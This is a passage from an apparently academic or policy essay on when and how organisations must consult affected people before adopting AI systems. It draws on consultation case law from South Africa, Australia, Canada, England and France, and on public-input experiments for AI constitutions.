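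Impact had met traditional leaders but had not consulted the communities themselves, and it had advertised in English and Afrikaans newspapers, though most people in those communities speak isiXhosa. In September 2022 the High Court set aside the exploration right and both renewals, rejecting the assumption that consulting a chief amounts to consulting everyone the chief leads. The Constitutional Court of South Africa's *Post Judgment Media Summary* (2026) lists the other grounds: the government had failed to consider marine life, climate change and the communities' cultural rights and livelihoods, and the company had not substantiated its claims about jobs and revenue.

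The Supreme Court of Appeal left those findings in place in 2024 but suspended the order. The companies had spent about R1.1 billion, and the challenge came almost eight years after the grant. They had also applied for a third renewal in July 2023, and the court thought a new round of public participation before the minister decided that application could repair the process.

On 14 August 2026 the Constitutional Court disagreed by seven judges to two and restored the High Court's order. Justice Kollapen held for the majority that the renewal procedure did not provide for consultation about whether to allow exploration at all, and that more consultation would not cure the other defects. He found that Impact had contributed to the unlawfulness and could not reasonably have believed that it had consulted people meaningfully. According to GroundUp's *Court victory for Wild Coast activists*, he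 also warned that allowing a later "cure" would encourage companies to bypass proper consultation. Justice Rogers, dissenting, would have let the original application go back for fresh consultation, which he thought would give the communities real influence without wasting the companies' money. He found it fanciful that companies would risk so much by deliberately consulting poorly.

The majority's view of why consultation matters also affects who should be consulted. It held that consultation affirms people's dignity by letting them take part, whether or not their views change the result. The Australian judges had mostly emphasised the information that a company gains. A few well-chosen people might provide that information, but if dignity also matters, the people affected need a chance to speak for themselves, and their leaders' knowledge of the coast cannot replace that.

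### Three ways to find the people an AI system affects

People affected by an AI system may live anywhere and may not know that it exists. The welfare department can list its current claimants and probably has records of the former claimants whose fraud investigations supplied the training data, but it cannot list the people who will lose their jobs next year and claim for the first time. Under Justice Lee's test, current claimants clearly have an existing interest, and former claimants may have one in how the department uses their records. Future claimants do not yet have an interest, though the model will score them too.

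The department could write to every household before signing the contract, explain the model and ask for comments. It would not have to choose representatives, which suits the dignity argument. The letter should go to all claimants, because the department won't know whom the model will flag until it has tested the model. A letter sent only to people already flagged would come too late to affect the purchase.

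Many households would not reply, though, and the replies would tend to come from people with time, confidence and fluent English. The department would need translations, a telephone line and perhaps meetings. Notification also depends on having an address, and police who point facial recognition cameras at a shopping street can't write in advance to everyone who will walk past.

Representative bodies such as claimants' associations, disability charities and migrant groups can study a technical proposal and collect evidence from many cases. Unlike a claimant replying to a letter, they may know that several people had the same problem. For the caseworkers, a union or works council would be the obvious choice.

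It can be hard to decide whom a representative body speaks for. Santos treated the Tiwi Land Council as a relevant person because of its statutory functions, but the clans had interests of their own. On the Wild Coast, even leaders with traditional authority could not speak for their communities. A charity that runs a helpline has a weaker claim to speak for claimants than the council or those leaders had to speak for their communities. The department could ask how a body reached its position and whether its members had a chance to shape it, much as courts do with native title groups. It should also check whom it has left out, because officials find it easy to consult the organisations they already work with. The Home Office, for example, discussed its 2023 protest regulations only with the police.

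The department could choose a panel of people at random, pay them, and give them several days to question the vendor and independent experts. This would reach people who belong to no organisation and are unlikely to answer a letter, and give them time to understand the system.

A panel drawn from the whole population might contain hardly any claimants, so the department should select the panel from its own records. Even then, the panel could miss small groups. If 4 per cent of claimants are Indigenous, a random panel of 50 would include two on average and have about a 13 per cent chance of including none (0.96^50). The department could reserve places for groups that the model is likely to treat worse, but it would have to guess which groups those are.

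A panel can give the department good information, but it would also leave 199,950 households with no opportunity to take part. Under the approach in *Tipakalippa*, a panel alone would therefore probably not be enough where claimants had a legal right to be consulted. The department could sensibly use one to prepare questions and identify problems before writing to everyone.

### Unpaid work and public relations

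Consulting the right people does not guarantee that they will benefit. Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, first released in 2020. They distinguished participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Much of the participation in machine learning is work, such as labelling training data, that developers neither acknowledge nor pay for properly. Consultation is often brief and leaves the developer in control. Participation as justice would require longer relationships in which the people affected have some power over what gets built.

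In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues distinguished participation that improves an algorithm's performance, participation that improves the design process, and participation through which a community explores its own needs. A company can collect a great deal of the first kind and present it as the third. Birhane and colleagues also cautioned that participation cannot solve every problem with AI and that companies can co-opt it.

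These criticisms apply to the welfare department. If it invited 40 disabled claimants to test the model and report wrong flags, they would be doing quality control for the vendor, and the department should pay them. It would have consulted them about whether to buy the model only if it also asked them that question and was willing to act on their answer.

Payment creates a difficulty because people who rely on the department's money may hesitate to criticise it. An independent organisation could recruit and pay participants, and keep their names from the department. The critics' demand for long relationships is harder to meet, because a procurement team may have only a few months and the claimants may have other commitments.

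### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, recruited about 1,000 American adults to help draft a constitution for an AI model, a list of principles that the model uses to judge its own answers. At the time, Anthropic trained its Claude models partly on a constitution that its staff had written.

The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic removed statements it considered irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible, turned the most widely supported of the rest into principles, and trained a small model on those principles. It trained a second model on its own constitution for comparison.

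Roughly half of the two constitutions overlapped. The public one placed more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model across nine social categories in a standard question-answering test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Anthropic then added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, released in March 2024.

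OpenAI ran similar exercises. In 2023 it gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic input. In August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world, compared their views with its written rules for how its models should behave, and changed some of the rules.

The Anthropic experiment is useful evidence that a company can turn public views into training instructions without making the model noticeably less capable. It was limited as consultation. The company decided which statements to keep and what, if anything, to do with the result. On Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, the experiment had most of the features of the fourth rung, consultation, and a few of the fifth, placation. The sample was built to resemble American adults, which is a reasonable way to ask what a general chatbot should value but a poor way to find the people it is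 most likely to harm. Nobody outside the United States took part, although people elsewhere would use the models.

Some researchers want to replace such invitations with a right. *The Right to AI* (2025), by Rashid Mushkani and colleagues, proposes one based on the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that a city's inhabitants should have a "right to the city". The paper treats AI as infrastructure and argues that individuals and communities should take part in developing and governing the systems that shape their lives. Drawing on nine case studies and Arnstein's ladder, it describes four levels of participation and recommends collective ownership of data and oversight by the people affected. Indigenous peoples have made related claims to consent over AI and data. A right held by everyone whose life AI shapes would address the complaint that companies consult only when it suits them.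 But it would still need a rule for deciding who gets a say about a particular system, because very large groups would have some claim to a say.

### Whether indeterminate groups make consultation unworkable

Objectors could say that *Tipakalippa* gives little guidance on AI. The Tiwi clans lived on known islands and had elders and family structures that a company could use to reach them. Welfare claimants have nothing similar. The Australian court also relied on an express duty to consult in the regulations. Under the Australian case law that Santos cited, judges are less likely to imply such a duty from general principles of fairness as the affected class grows, and they require less consultation if they do.

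That last point is a strong reason not to expect courts to create broad duties to consult about AI on their own, but it doesn't show that consultation would be unworkable if a legislature required it. A benefits agency usually knows far more about its claimants than an oil company knows about coastal communities. It records their addresses, and often their languages and disabilities, because it needs those details to pay them. Banks, employers, schools and hospitals hold similar details about their customers, staff, pupils and patients. A group without a leader is difficult to negotiate with, but its members can still reply to a letter.

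The department may not know which claimants the model will treat badly. It can still consult the whole class about the purchase, test the model on past claims, and go back to any group with an unusually high rate of false flags. That group was already on the original list, so the department would only be learning whom to ask again. Future claimants are not on the list, but people who first claimed last year could probably anticipate many of their concerns.

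The objection is much stronger for a general chatbot. Almost anyone might use it, and what users do with it may affect others. Few of these people have an existing interest that sets them apart from the general public, and the company can't identify most of them. A duty to consult each of them would be unworkable. Open comment and random panels are more realistic, although the company could still approach groups with a distinct stake, such as teachers if it planned to sell the chatbot to schools.

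Industry objects to strict consultation duties because, if one overlooked group can undo an approval, a cautious organisation will either consult endlessly or avoid the project. To address this, a legislature could require the organisation to publish a list of the groups it plans to consult, allow a month or two for others to ask to join, and give reasons for refusing anyone. A court could then focus on those refusals and on groups the organisation should obviously have found. This procedure would not protect people who never saw the list, so the organisation would still have to write to everyone whose address it holds.

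## Consulting before the decision is made

Writing to all 200,000 households would achieve little if the welfare department had already committed to the model. To prevent this, the first Gunning principle requires public bodies to consult at a formative stage, while the proposal can still change.

Consultation can come too early as well as too late. *Consult Too Late and It Might Be Thrown Out*, a guide from the Consultation Institute, a British body that advises on consultations, gives the example of a cycle lane. A council consults in time if it publishes two possible routes with maps and costs and has not chosen between them. It is too late if the council has approved a route, hired the contractor and is asking only what colour to paint the lines. It is too early if the council has only a plan to think about transport, because nobody can say much about that. The Gunning principles did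 not apply to the survey in *Eveleigh* for much the same reason.

A public body may already favour one option when it consults. In *R (Sardar) v Watford Borough Council* (2006), a case about taxi licences, the High Court accepted that a council can form a provisional view first, and thought it should disclose that view so that people can respond. The judge considered it different in kind to adopt a policy in principle and then consult only on timing and details. Consulting too late is a separate fault from predetermination, or having a closed mind. It is usually easier to prove because it depends on what the body has already done, not on what its members were thinking.

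For environmental permits, the equivalent standard is Article 6(4) of the Aarhus Convention, which requires early participation while all options are open. Read literally, this is stricter than English law, since a council that has narrowed its choice to two cycle routes has already closed some options. The convention's compliance committee has read the phrase more practically. It accepts that governments decide large projects in stages and that later stages may settle details within an option chosen earlier, as long as the public could take part before officials chose it.

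The committee is less tolerant when a choice remains open in law but not in practice. Slovakia left two reactors at its Mochovce nuclear power station unfinished in the 1990s, and in 2008 its regulator approved changes to their design without involving the public. The government argued that people could take part later, when the operator applied for a licence to run the reactors. In 2010 the committee rejected that argument because the reactors would already be built by then, and a legal power to refuse the licence was not enough if nobody would realistically use it.

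### Signs that officials have already decided

Officials rarely write down that a consultation came too late, so courts have to infer it from what they did beforehand.

A signed contract is the most obvious sign that the decision has already been made, though its terms matter more than the signature. If the welfare department can leave the contract after the pilot without paying anything, claimants could still persuade it to stop. If it owes the vendor three years of fees regardless of what claimants say, rejecting the model is possible formally but unlikely in practice, much as refusing the Mochovce licence was.

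A public pledge can have the same effect. The Consultation Institute mentions a council that lost its case because a politician had already promised the decision in a manifesto. The effect presumably depends a lot on how specific the promise was. A minister who promises to reduce benefit fraud has left open whether to use a model at all, but one who names the vendor and announces a national launch date leaves claimants little to discuss.

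Practical steps are harder to interpret because some are needed to produce a proposal. The department has to test the model on old records before it can say how accurate it is. It would be a worse sign if the department had trained every investigator to use the model, closed the team that used to pick claims for checking, or counted the expected savings in next year's budget. Those steps don't help anyone understand the proposal, and each makes it harder to abandon.

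The Consultation Institute recommends publishing a table of what people can and cannot still influence, and suggests listing approved budgets and committed resources among the fixed points. This is honest and saves people from wasting time on closed questions, but it could also make a late consultation look respectable. The department could truthfully list its contract as fixed and then consult claimants only on minor details.

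### The KSM mine

A government that consulted early may still have a duty to consult again. In June 2026 a Canadian court required British Columbia to consult again about a mine it had approved 12 years earlier.

The Kerr-Sulphurets-Mitchell (KSM) project is Seabridge Gold's proposed gold, copper, silver and molybdenum mine in the north-west of the province. In July 2014 it received an environmental assessment certificate, which would expire unless the company had "substantially started" the project by 2019. The province extended the deadline twice, once so that the company could look for commercial partners and once because of Covid-19. In July 2024 it found that the company had met the condition, which kept the certificate in force for the life of the mine, up to 52 years.

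The Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha, a small First Nation, went to court. According to Seaman's *BC Supreme Court reaffirms that Crown consultation obligations to Indigenous peoples*, the province had treated them for years as part of the Gitxsan Nation, whose territory lies further east. It had therefore assessed the project assuming that they had no strong claim to the site. The Nation disputed this, and in December 2021, a month after the second extension, it received the province's updated study of its history. The study placed the planned tailings facility, where the company would store mine waste, inside the Nation's territory. The province corrected its consultation database in 2023 but did not deepen its consultation before making the 2024 finding.

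The province argued that it had consulted the Nation before 2014 and could do so again in later processes. Justice Emily Burke disagreed, relying on a 2014 ruling about another mine. In that case, the court had distinguished repeating the consultation on a project's impact from consulting on the narrow new question of whether the project could still go ahead after years of delay. She wrote that the Nation had worked with the province on the study in good faith, and that "at a critical time" the province had in effect disregarded its conclusions without good reason (Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha Nation (2026) quotes the passage). She quashed the finding and gave the Nation 90 days to make written submissions before the province decided again.

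Without the 2024 finding, the KSM certificate would have lapsed and the company might have needed a new environmental review. The finding therefore had an effect of its own, even though it authorised no harm beyond what the 2014 certificate already covered. In *Rio Tinto*, by contrast, the sale of surplus electricity had not affected the river.

Seabridge had already done a lot of work on the project. *British Columbia court reopens Seabridge Gold's approval fight* (Mining.com) lists a 17-kilometre access road, foundations for the power system, camps and earthworks. The company says it has spent $1.2 billion, including $208 million since it applied for the finding in January 2024, according to *B.C. court finds province didn't properly consult First Nation* (CKPG Today, 2026). The province still had to consult, though the spending may well influence what it decides next.

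The parties then disagreed about what the court had decided. Seabridge's chief executive, Rudi Fronk, said it had confirmed that the finding was reasonable. The judge had written that courts defer to officials on whether enough physical work has taken place, but she had not ruled on that question. SkeenaWild, the conservation group that raised it, pointed this out in *BC Supreme Court strikes down substantial start determination for KSM mine*. Fronk also expected the new process to cover only whether the company had substantially started the mine by July 2024.

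Both sides went back to Justice Burke for clarification. In November she sent the finding back to the province and required "deep consultation" with the Nation, according to Powless (2026), in *Court quashes B.C. mine's substantial start determination, orders consultation*. NetNewsLedger's *B.C. court confirms KSM start designation quashed and consultation required* (2026) adds that the consultation must happen before the province reconsiders. The company, Seabridge Gold, announced the same ruling under the headline *Court Decision on Court Orders Leaves Environmental Assessment Approval Unaffected* (2026). The 2014 certificate remains in effect for now, but whether it lasts for the life of the mine depends on a new finding.

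The approval's expiry date makes the case relevant to AI. The statute required the company to justify keeping its approval, and the province had learned something important in the meantime. An AI contract that renews automatically never requires anyone to justify continuing. If the welfare department's approval lapsed after two years unless managers decided to continue, claimants could be consulted about a definite decision, and by then there would be evidence of whom the model had flagged.

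The province's courts have also scrutinized decisions that leave the activity itself unchanged. In a separate 2026 case, the Supreme Court of British Columbia set aside the minister's approval of a forest licence transfer because the province had not properly consulted the Gitanyow Hereditary Chiefs. The transfer created no new right to cut trees, but McCarthy Tétrault's *Consultation commitments and commercial consequences* concludes that transfers can still require deep consultation. The ruling rested partly on the province's commitments about how it would consult, so it may not apply to a department that has made no such commitments.

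### The French rule on new technology

French courts have applied a timing rule to AI more often than any others, in cases concerning employees. Under Article L.2312-8 of the French labour code, a company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council on matters affecting how it is organised and run, including "the introduction of new technologies" and any major change to health, safety or working conditions. The employer may reject the council's opinion but may not go ahead until the consultation is over.

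Until 2018, the rule covered only important projects to introduce new technology, and only if they were likely to affect matters such as jobs, pay, training or working conditions. The current text mentions new technologies without either limit, and employers and works councils disagree about whether the limits still apply.

The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris's *Ordonnance de référé* (2025), issued in a dispute at France Télévisions, summarises the French courts' fairly precise test for when an employer has made a decision. The employer must consult before its management commits the company to something definite enough to affect its organisation or general running. This applies even if the practical measures are still missing, as long as discussing them later could not reopen the principle. Where a project involves a series of decisions, the employer must consult before each one. This is close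 to the line the English court drew in Watford, but the French test makes clear that one early consultation will not cover everything that follows.

### Four rulings on AI at work

On 14 February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's AI project until the company finished consulting its works council. The company had told the council in January 2024 that it planned to introduce several AI applications. The council repeatedly asked to be consulted, and sued in June. The company opened a consultation in September, but it was already using the tools and said it was only testing them (CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*). The court disagreed. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the evidence showed that everyone who reported to the chief operating officer had access to Finovox, a program that checks documents for fraud, and that the company had trained its whole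 communications department to use Synthesia, which generates videos. The court held that this was a first implementation and went beyond the experimenting a company needs to do before it can present a finished project. It set a penalty of €1,000 per day for each violation, though the council had asked for €50,000 per day, and awarded the council €5,000 in damages.

On 15 July 2025, a judge in Créteil suspended a trade press company's use of AI tools until consultation with its works council was complete. The company had given its journalists tools that polished articles, transcribed recordings, summarised texts and drafted articles from the transcripts, and had repeatedly refused to negotiate with the council about how to use them. The judge found it beyond serious dispute that AI is a new technology and that its use in the press was likely to affect working conditions. According to CMS's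 *L'IA suspendue*, this was the first time a French judge had expressly applied the "new technologies" wording to an AI tool. The judge let the company's working groups on AI continue, which seems sensible because they could still help shape a plan, whereas the journalists were already working with the tools.

**Paris, 2 September 2025.** The public broadcaster France Télévisions had introduced two tools, and the judge reached a different conclusion about each.

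The first, Raiponse, was a chatbot that answered employees' questions about human resources. The company had consulted its works council about the original version in 2022. In March 2025 it launched a second version for 1,500 employees, replacing the older language-processing software with a large language model. The council worried that wrong answers might lead employees to give up benefits they were entitled to. The judge replied that the old version had answered only about 85 per cent of questions correctly, so the risk was not new. She found that the upgrade added topics and documents but that the council had not shown any change likely to affect employees, so the company did not have to consult again.

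The second tool, MedIAGen, was a secure platform through which employees could use commercial generative AI and build their own assistants for routine tasks. About 800 people had been using it since the second quarter of 2024, and the company wanted to offer it to everyone. It argued that MedIAGen was only a gateway to products already on the market, which some employees were using anyway, and that nobody had to use it. The judge pointed to the company's own documents, which described automating everyday tasks to make operations more efficient and required training before use. The company had never consulted the works council about the platform, so the rollout still counted as a first introduction. She ordered the company to begin consulting within 15 days and to suspend the rollout until the consultation was finished, with a penalty of €1,500 per day for disobeying either order. She refused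 the council's request for damages because the company's duty to consult had been open to serious dispute.

On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal ruled on a specialist media company that had adopted a policy on general tools such as ChatGPT and put an editorial assistant on its intranet. The assistant transcribed recordings, corrected and rephrased text, and suggested headlines. The court held that a technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere, and that employees' earlier private use of AI did not remove the duty to consult. The assistant was likely to significantly affect working conditions and the kind and amount of work people did. Flichy Grangé's *Consultation with the Workers' Council before introducing AI technologies into the company* (2026) reports that the court suspended the tools until the consultation was over.

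The first three rulings are interim, made quickly and without a full trial, so the Court of Appeal's ruling carries more weight. All four concern organised employees who have an elected council and a statute that names new technologies. The welfare department's claimants have no such council or statute, so they would have to rely on the judges' reasoning about timing, which does not depend on employment law.

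The ruling on Raiponse is the hardest to accept. A program that picks from prepared answers on about 175 topics may pick the wrong one, but a language model can write a fluent answer that matches no company rule, and employees may find that error harder to notice. The company's description of the upgrade listed new functions such as drafting text and translating. The 85 per cent figure described the old version, and the judge cited no figure for the new one. She may still have been right on the evidence, since the works council apparently did not explain how the new functions would affect employees. A council that wants a second consultation after an upgrade would have a stronger case if it gave the court a comparison of the two versions' mistakes.

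### Loiseau's objections

Grégoire Loiseau, a law professor who leads work on employment-law doctrine at the firm CMS Francis Lefebvre, agreed with the Paris judge about Raiponse and criticised her decision on MedIAGen, raising two objections in CMS's *Intelligence artificielle*. His firm advises employers, but the objections deserve an answer.

Loiseau first objects that the judge ordered a consultation on a mere suspicion of risk. She admitted that the platform's effect on employees was not precisely known and relied on potential effects. Loiseau reads the change in the labour code differently. Before the reform, one employee body dealt with jobs and pay and another with health and safety, and the old wording marked the boundary between them. When the government merged the two bodies, it no longer needed that boundary. In his view, it did not mean to let a works council demand consultation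 without identifying any effect on employees. The council need not prove that harm has happened, but it should be able to describe a foreseeable risk in concrete terms. He adds that 800 people had used MedIAGen for months, which was long enough to find out how it affected their work.

This argument is partly persuasive. Software companies constantly add AI features to office programs, and a duty to consult about every one, even without evidence of any effect, would overload works councils with paperwork and probably make them less attentive to the tools that matter. The Court of Appeal took a broad view of what is new but still relied on the assistant's likely effect on people's work, so it did not go that far either.

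But the months of use weaken the employer's case at least as much as the council's. France Télévisions controlled the platform and was far better placed to find out who was using it and for what, so if nobody knew its effects after a year, the company seems more to blame. One purpose of consultation is to discover effects that the organisation has missed, as the Australian judges said about the Tiwi Islands. If the council had to describe the risk in detail first, it would need information that consultation is meant to uncover. The judge also relied on more than suspicion, because she took the aims of automation and efficiency from the company's own presentations. A workable compromise would be to ask whether the organisation's own documents, or early use of the tool, indicate a change in people's work or entitlements. For example, a company could hardly claim that a tool will not affect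 employees after telling its board that it will save thousands of hours.

Loiseau's second objection is that consulting people about a plan the company has already carried out is normally pointless, because their opinion can no longer affect it. He argues that a court should suspend a tool only if the company can still take the opinion into account and correct how it uses the tool. He accepts that AI differs from an office relocation, because a company can stop using a tool after starting. But he says suspension always has drawbacks, which judges should weigh against the benefit of consulting.

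### Whether software can be paused

Late consultation might seem much more useful for AI than for buildings, because software can be switched off. Consulting a town about a dam that has already been built is of no use, but a court can suspend a chatbot during consultation, and the company can restore it unchanged three months later if nobody persuades it otherwise. If that is right, courts could be generous in ordering late consultation about AI.

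This was largely true of MedIAGen. The platform was optional, most employees did not have it yet, and they could do their jobs without it. The judge thought suspension appropriate because the company's final decision could still benefit from the council's opinion.

The Raiponse upgrade would have been harder to suspend. The vendor had stopped maintaining the old version on 28 February 2025, shortly before the new one went live, and France Télévisions told the court that it could not suspend the upgrade. Going back would presumably have meant having no chatbot at all. Employees could have managed by calling the human resources department, but it would be much harder to manage without a system that had replaced the people who used to do the work.

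Suspending a tool also doesn't undo what it has already done. If a court suspended the welfare department's model after six months, there would be no new flags, but some claimants would already have gone without rent money. The old scores would remain in investigators' files and could pass from one file to another long after the department turned the model off.

Suspension may cause some of the harm that a tool was meant to prevent. France Télévisions said it built MedIAGen after noticing that more employees were using work computers to connect to outside AI services, where the company could not protect its data. Suspending the platform may have sent some of them back to those services. The order does not discuss this risk, and Loiseau is right that judges should consider it.

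An organisation can easily pause new software while its old way of working still exists, but pausing gets harder as it dismantles the old way. When a mine is being developed, officials can track the spending and count the kilometres of road built. With AI, the irreversible steps are mostly things an organisation stops doing, such as keeping experienced investigators, and these are difficult to see from outside. An agency that wants to keep its options open should therefore avoid dismissing staff or switching off old systems until it has consulted, and should say publicly that it is keeping them. A court could reasonably treat a failure to do so as evidence that the agency had already decided.

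These rulings don't settle whether late consultation makes a difference. The judges suspended the tools before the works councils had given their opinions, and the employers may have heard those opinions and then restored the tools unchanged. The argument for suspending a tool is that it removes one reason to disregard the council's opinion, since a company will be reluctant to withdraw a tool its employees already use every day.

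### Pilots, updates and renewals

Two more French rulings from early 2026 address the steps that agencies and companies are most likely to consider too minor for consultation.

The first concerned a company's four-month voluntary trial of Copilot 365, Microsoft's AI assistant, among its employees. The works council appointed an expert to study the effects, and on 10 February the Paris court cancelled the appointment. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* gives two reasons, either of which would have been enough. The trial was short and optional, and the company had not yet decided to deploy the tool. The tool's effects on health and working conditions were also hypothetical or very limited, because it was not tied to particular tasks or jobs. The council had relied on the rule about major changes to working conditions, so the court did not have to consider the wording on new technologies.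 CMS thinks the outcome would have been the same under that wording, but the Court of Appeal's broader approach three months later makes that less certain.

In the other case, a company's licence had run out for a program that recorded employees' skills and generated their CVs, and the company planned to replace it with two new programs. The company argued that the old program already used AI and that the new ones did much the same. On 29 January the Nanterre court largely accepted this but still required consultation. According to CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA*, one reason was that the whole company would use the new programs, whereas two business units had used the old one. Managers would also draw on the data in annual reviews, which could influence employees' careers.

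These cases and the KSM rulings suggest a rule of thumb that an organisation should consult while people's replies can still stop or reshape the system. It should consult again if a later step exposes more people to the system or puts its outputs to a new use, or if the organisation learns that the likely harm is more serious than it thought.

| Step | Telling people is probably enough | Consult first |
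|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Short, voluntary and with a fixed end; the old process keeps running | People cannot opt out, whole teams use it, or it affects pay or benefits |
| Update | Same people, same use, earlier consultation, and tests find no new kind of error | New users, new uses for the outputs, or different people bearing the errors |
| Renewal | Same system and reach, with no new evidence of harm | Wider reach, new evidence of harm, or no consultation the first time |

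Under this rule the welfare department should consult before its regional pilot, even if its managers regard the pilot as an experiment because it lasts only six months and they have not decided to extend it. Claimants in the region cannot volunteer or refuse, and an investigator could withhold their money from the first week. The Copilot trial did not require consultation because employees could ignore the tool. If the welfare department trains all caseworkers in the region and expects them to act on the flags, their position is closer to that of the communications department in the 2025 Nanterre case.

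The department could avoid much of this by running the model silently on new claims, without showing anyone the flags or stopping any payment, and comparing the results with its investigators' choices. That would be a genuine experiment, and it would give the department something definite to consult about, such as how often the model flagged disabled claimants by mistake. The first consultation could then cover only the use of people's records and the conditions for stopping, and a fuller one could follow before any flag reached an investigator. This fits the French requirement to consult at each stage of a complex project. It also eases the problem that people need a concrete proposal to respond to, but developing one tends to commit the organisation to it.

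Updates are harder, because the department may not be the one making them. A vendor can replace the model behind a product overnight, several times a year. Nobody could run a public consultation each time, and a security fix couldn't wait for one. Loiseau points to the EU's 2024 directive on platform work, which covers people who find work through apps. It requires consultation when a platform introduces automated monitoring or decision-making systems or substantially changes their use. Deciding which changes are substantial is hard, and an organisation in a hurry will tend to classify its own as minor.

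The department could settle this during the first consultation by agreeing with claimants' groups to test every new version of the model on a fixed set of past claims before using it. If the old version wrongly flagged 5 per cent of disabled claimants in the set and the new one 7 per cent, the department would keep the old version and consult the groups again. The vendor's contract would have to let the department refuse updates, because otherwise consultation could not change the outcome. Claimants would lose their say over small changes, and the department would need to refresh the set of claims as it became out of date. Still, both sides would have accepted the test before anyone knew which update would fail it.

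Renewals are the easiest step to overlook because nothing seems to change. In France, renewing an unchanged tool's licence probably doesn't require consultation if the employer consulted when introducing it. The KSM rulings point to a somewhat stricter approach when the organisation knows more than it did at the start, as a department nearly always will after two years of flags. Renewal is also one of the few times when leaving costs little, because the contract is ending anyway. The department should consult several months before the contract expires, while it can still find another vendor or return to choosing claims by hand. If it waits until the last fortnight, it will have to renew whatever people say, to keep the checks running.

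## What the people consulted must be told

Consulting people at the right time does little good if they cannot tell how the proposal would affect them. The second Gunning principle requires giving them enough information to respond intelligently, and Canadian courts expect real answers to the questions Indigenous peoples ask. Judges in England and Canada have had to decide how much information is enough, and in one Canadian case a very large amount was almost useless to the people consulted.

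### Clyde River and the 3,926 pages

Clyde River is a mostly Inuit hamlet on the north-east coast of Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Its residents hunt narwhal, bowhead whales, seals and polar bears, and a 1993 treaty protects their right to do so. In 2011 three companies asked the National Energy Board, then the federal regulator, for permission to look for oil and gas in nearby waters. From July to November each year for five years, their ships would tow airguns that send sound waves through the water.

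In spring 2013 the Board held public meetings in four communities. Residents asked the companies which animals the testing would affect, and how. In Pond Inlet the companies replied that this was difficult to answer "because we're not the core experts". In Clyde River they pointed to a section of their environmental assessment. The Board suspended its review until the companies could give better answers, and in August they filed a document of 3,926 pages. It was posted on the Board's website and delivered to the hamlet offices, but only a fraction of it was in Inuktitut. Internet access in Nunavut is slow and expensive, and the former mayor of Clyde River could not download the file. Nobody checked whether residents could use the document or whether it answered their questions. The Board resumed its review and approved the testing in June 2014.

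In *Clyde River (Hamlet) v. Petroleum Geo-Services Inc* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously quashed the approval. The government accepted that it owed deep consultation, but the Court held that a "practically inaccessible document dump", delivered months after people had asked their questions in person, was not true consultation.

The judges also found that the Board had studied what the noise might do to the animals, including permanent hearing damage, but not how it would affect the treaty right to hunt them, which its report never mentioned. Nobody had made clear to the Inuit that the government was relying on the Board's review as its own consultation, so they did not know how much depended on those meetings. They had no funding and no oral hearing, while the First Nation in *Chippewas of the Thames*, decided the same day, had both. The Court thought the assessment could have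 ended very differently if the Inuit had been able to pay for their own scientific evidence and test the companies' evidence.

The Court said that not every consultation needs hearings and funding, but the core of its ruling carries over to other settings. People need answers to the questions they asked, about the interest they stand to lose, in a language and format they can use. If a claimant asked the welfare department whether its fraud model tends to flag people who are often in hospital, posting the vendor's technical manual would repeat the companies' mistake.

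### Haringey and the missing alternatives

A short and readable document can mislead people too. Until 2013 a national scheme reduced or removed council tax, a local property tax, for poor households in England. The government then made local councils responsible for this support, with about 10 per cent less money, and required each council to consult on a draft scheme. The London Borough of Haringey expected a shortfall of up to £5.7 million and proposed to cut support by about a fifth for everyone except pensioners. It delivered a booklet and questionnaire to 36,000 households.

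Haringey wrote as though the government's cut left it no choice. It could have raised council tax, reduced other services or drawn on its reserves, which were £76.8 million that March. Its booklet mentioned none of these options, and the main questions were about how to share out the loss. Of nearly 1,300 replies, about ten suggested cutting services and eleven suggested raising the tax.

In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), all five judges held that the consultation was unlawful. The statute required Haringey to consult only on its own draft, but the council should still have briefly mentioned the other ways of covering the funding shortfall and its reasons for rejecting them. About 58 per cent of English councils had covered at least part of the shortfall by other means. Birmingham, which had proposed a similar cut, set out the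 alternatives in a few lines and asked residents about them, and Lord Wilson thought this was fair.

The lower courts had excused Haringey for not mentioning the alternatives, on the ground that these were reasonably obvious. Lord Wilson replied that even people who knew a council could raise taxes would not know why this one had decided against it. He was still unsure of the reason after reading Haringey's evidence. The council had also presented the cut as settled, which made any other option look irrelevant.

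Unless the statute settles the point, Lord Reed's test requires a body to disclose alternatives only if people need to know about them to express meaningful views on the proposal. He gave a consultation on closing a particular courthouse as an example where people did not need to know. Where disclosure is required, an outline of the realistic options is enough, because a long and complicated document would defeat the purpose. Lord Wilson added that fairness tends to demand more when a body consults poor people or plans to take away something people already have.

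Both conditions apply to the welfare department's claimants. If the Gunning principles governed its consultation, the department would probably have to tell claimants that it could instead check a random sample of claims, hire more investigators, or simplify the forms on which honest people make mistakes, and explain why it preferred the model. This explanation would take about half a page.

### Clifford and the undisclosed savings

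In September 2023 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consulted on tightening the Work Capability Assessment, a test of whether illness or disability should excuse a benefit claimant from looking for work. Claimants in the group with the most serious limitations received an extra £390.06 a month and did not have to prepare for work. Most of the options would have made it harder to qualify for that group.

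The DWP presented this largely as help. It said people in the group were automatically excluded from employment support, although they could already use it if they wished. It also produced an Easy Read version for people who might struggle with the main paper, such as those with learning disabilities, but that version left out the fact that anyone would lose money.

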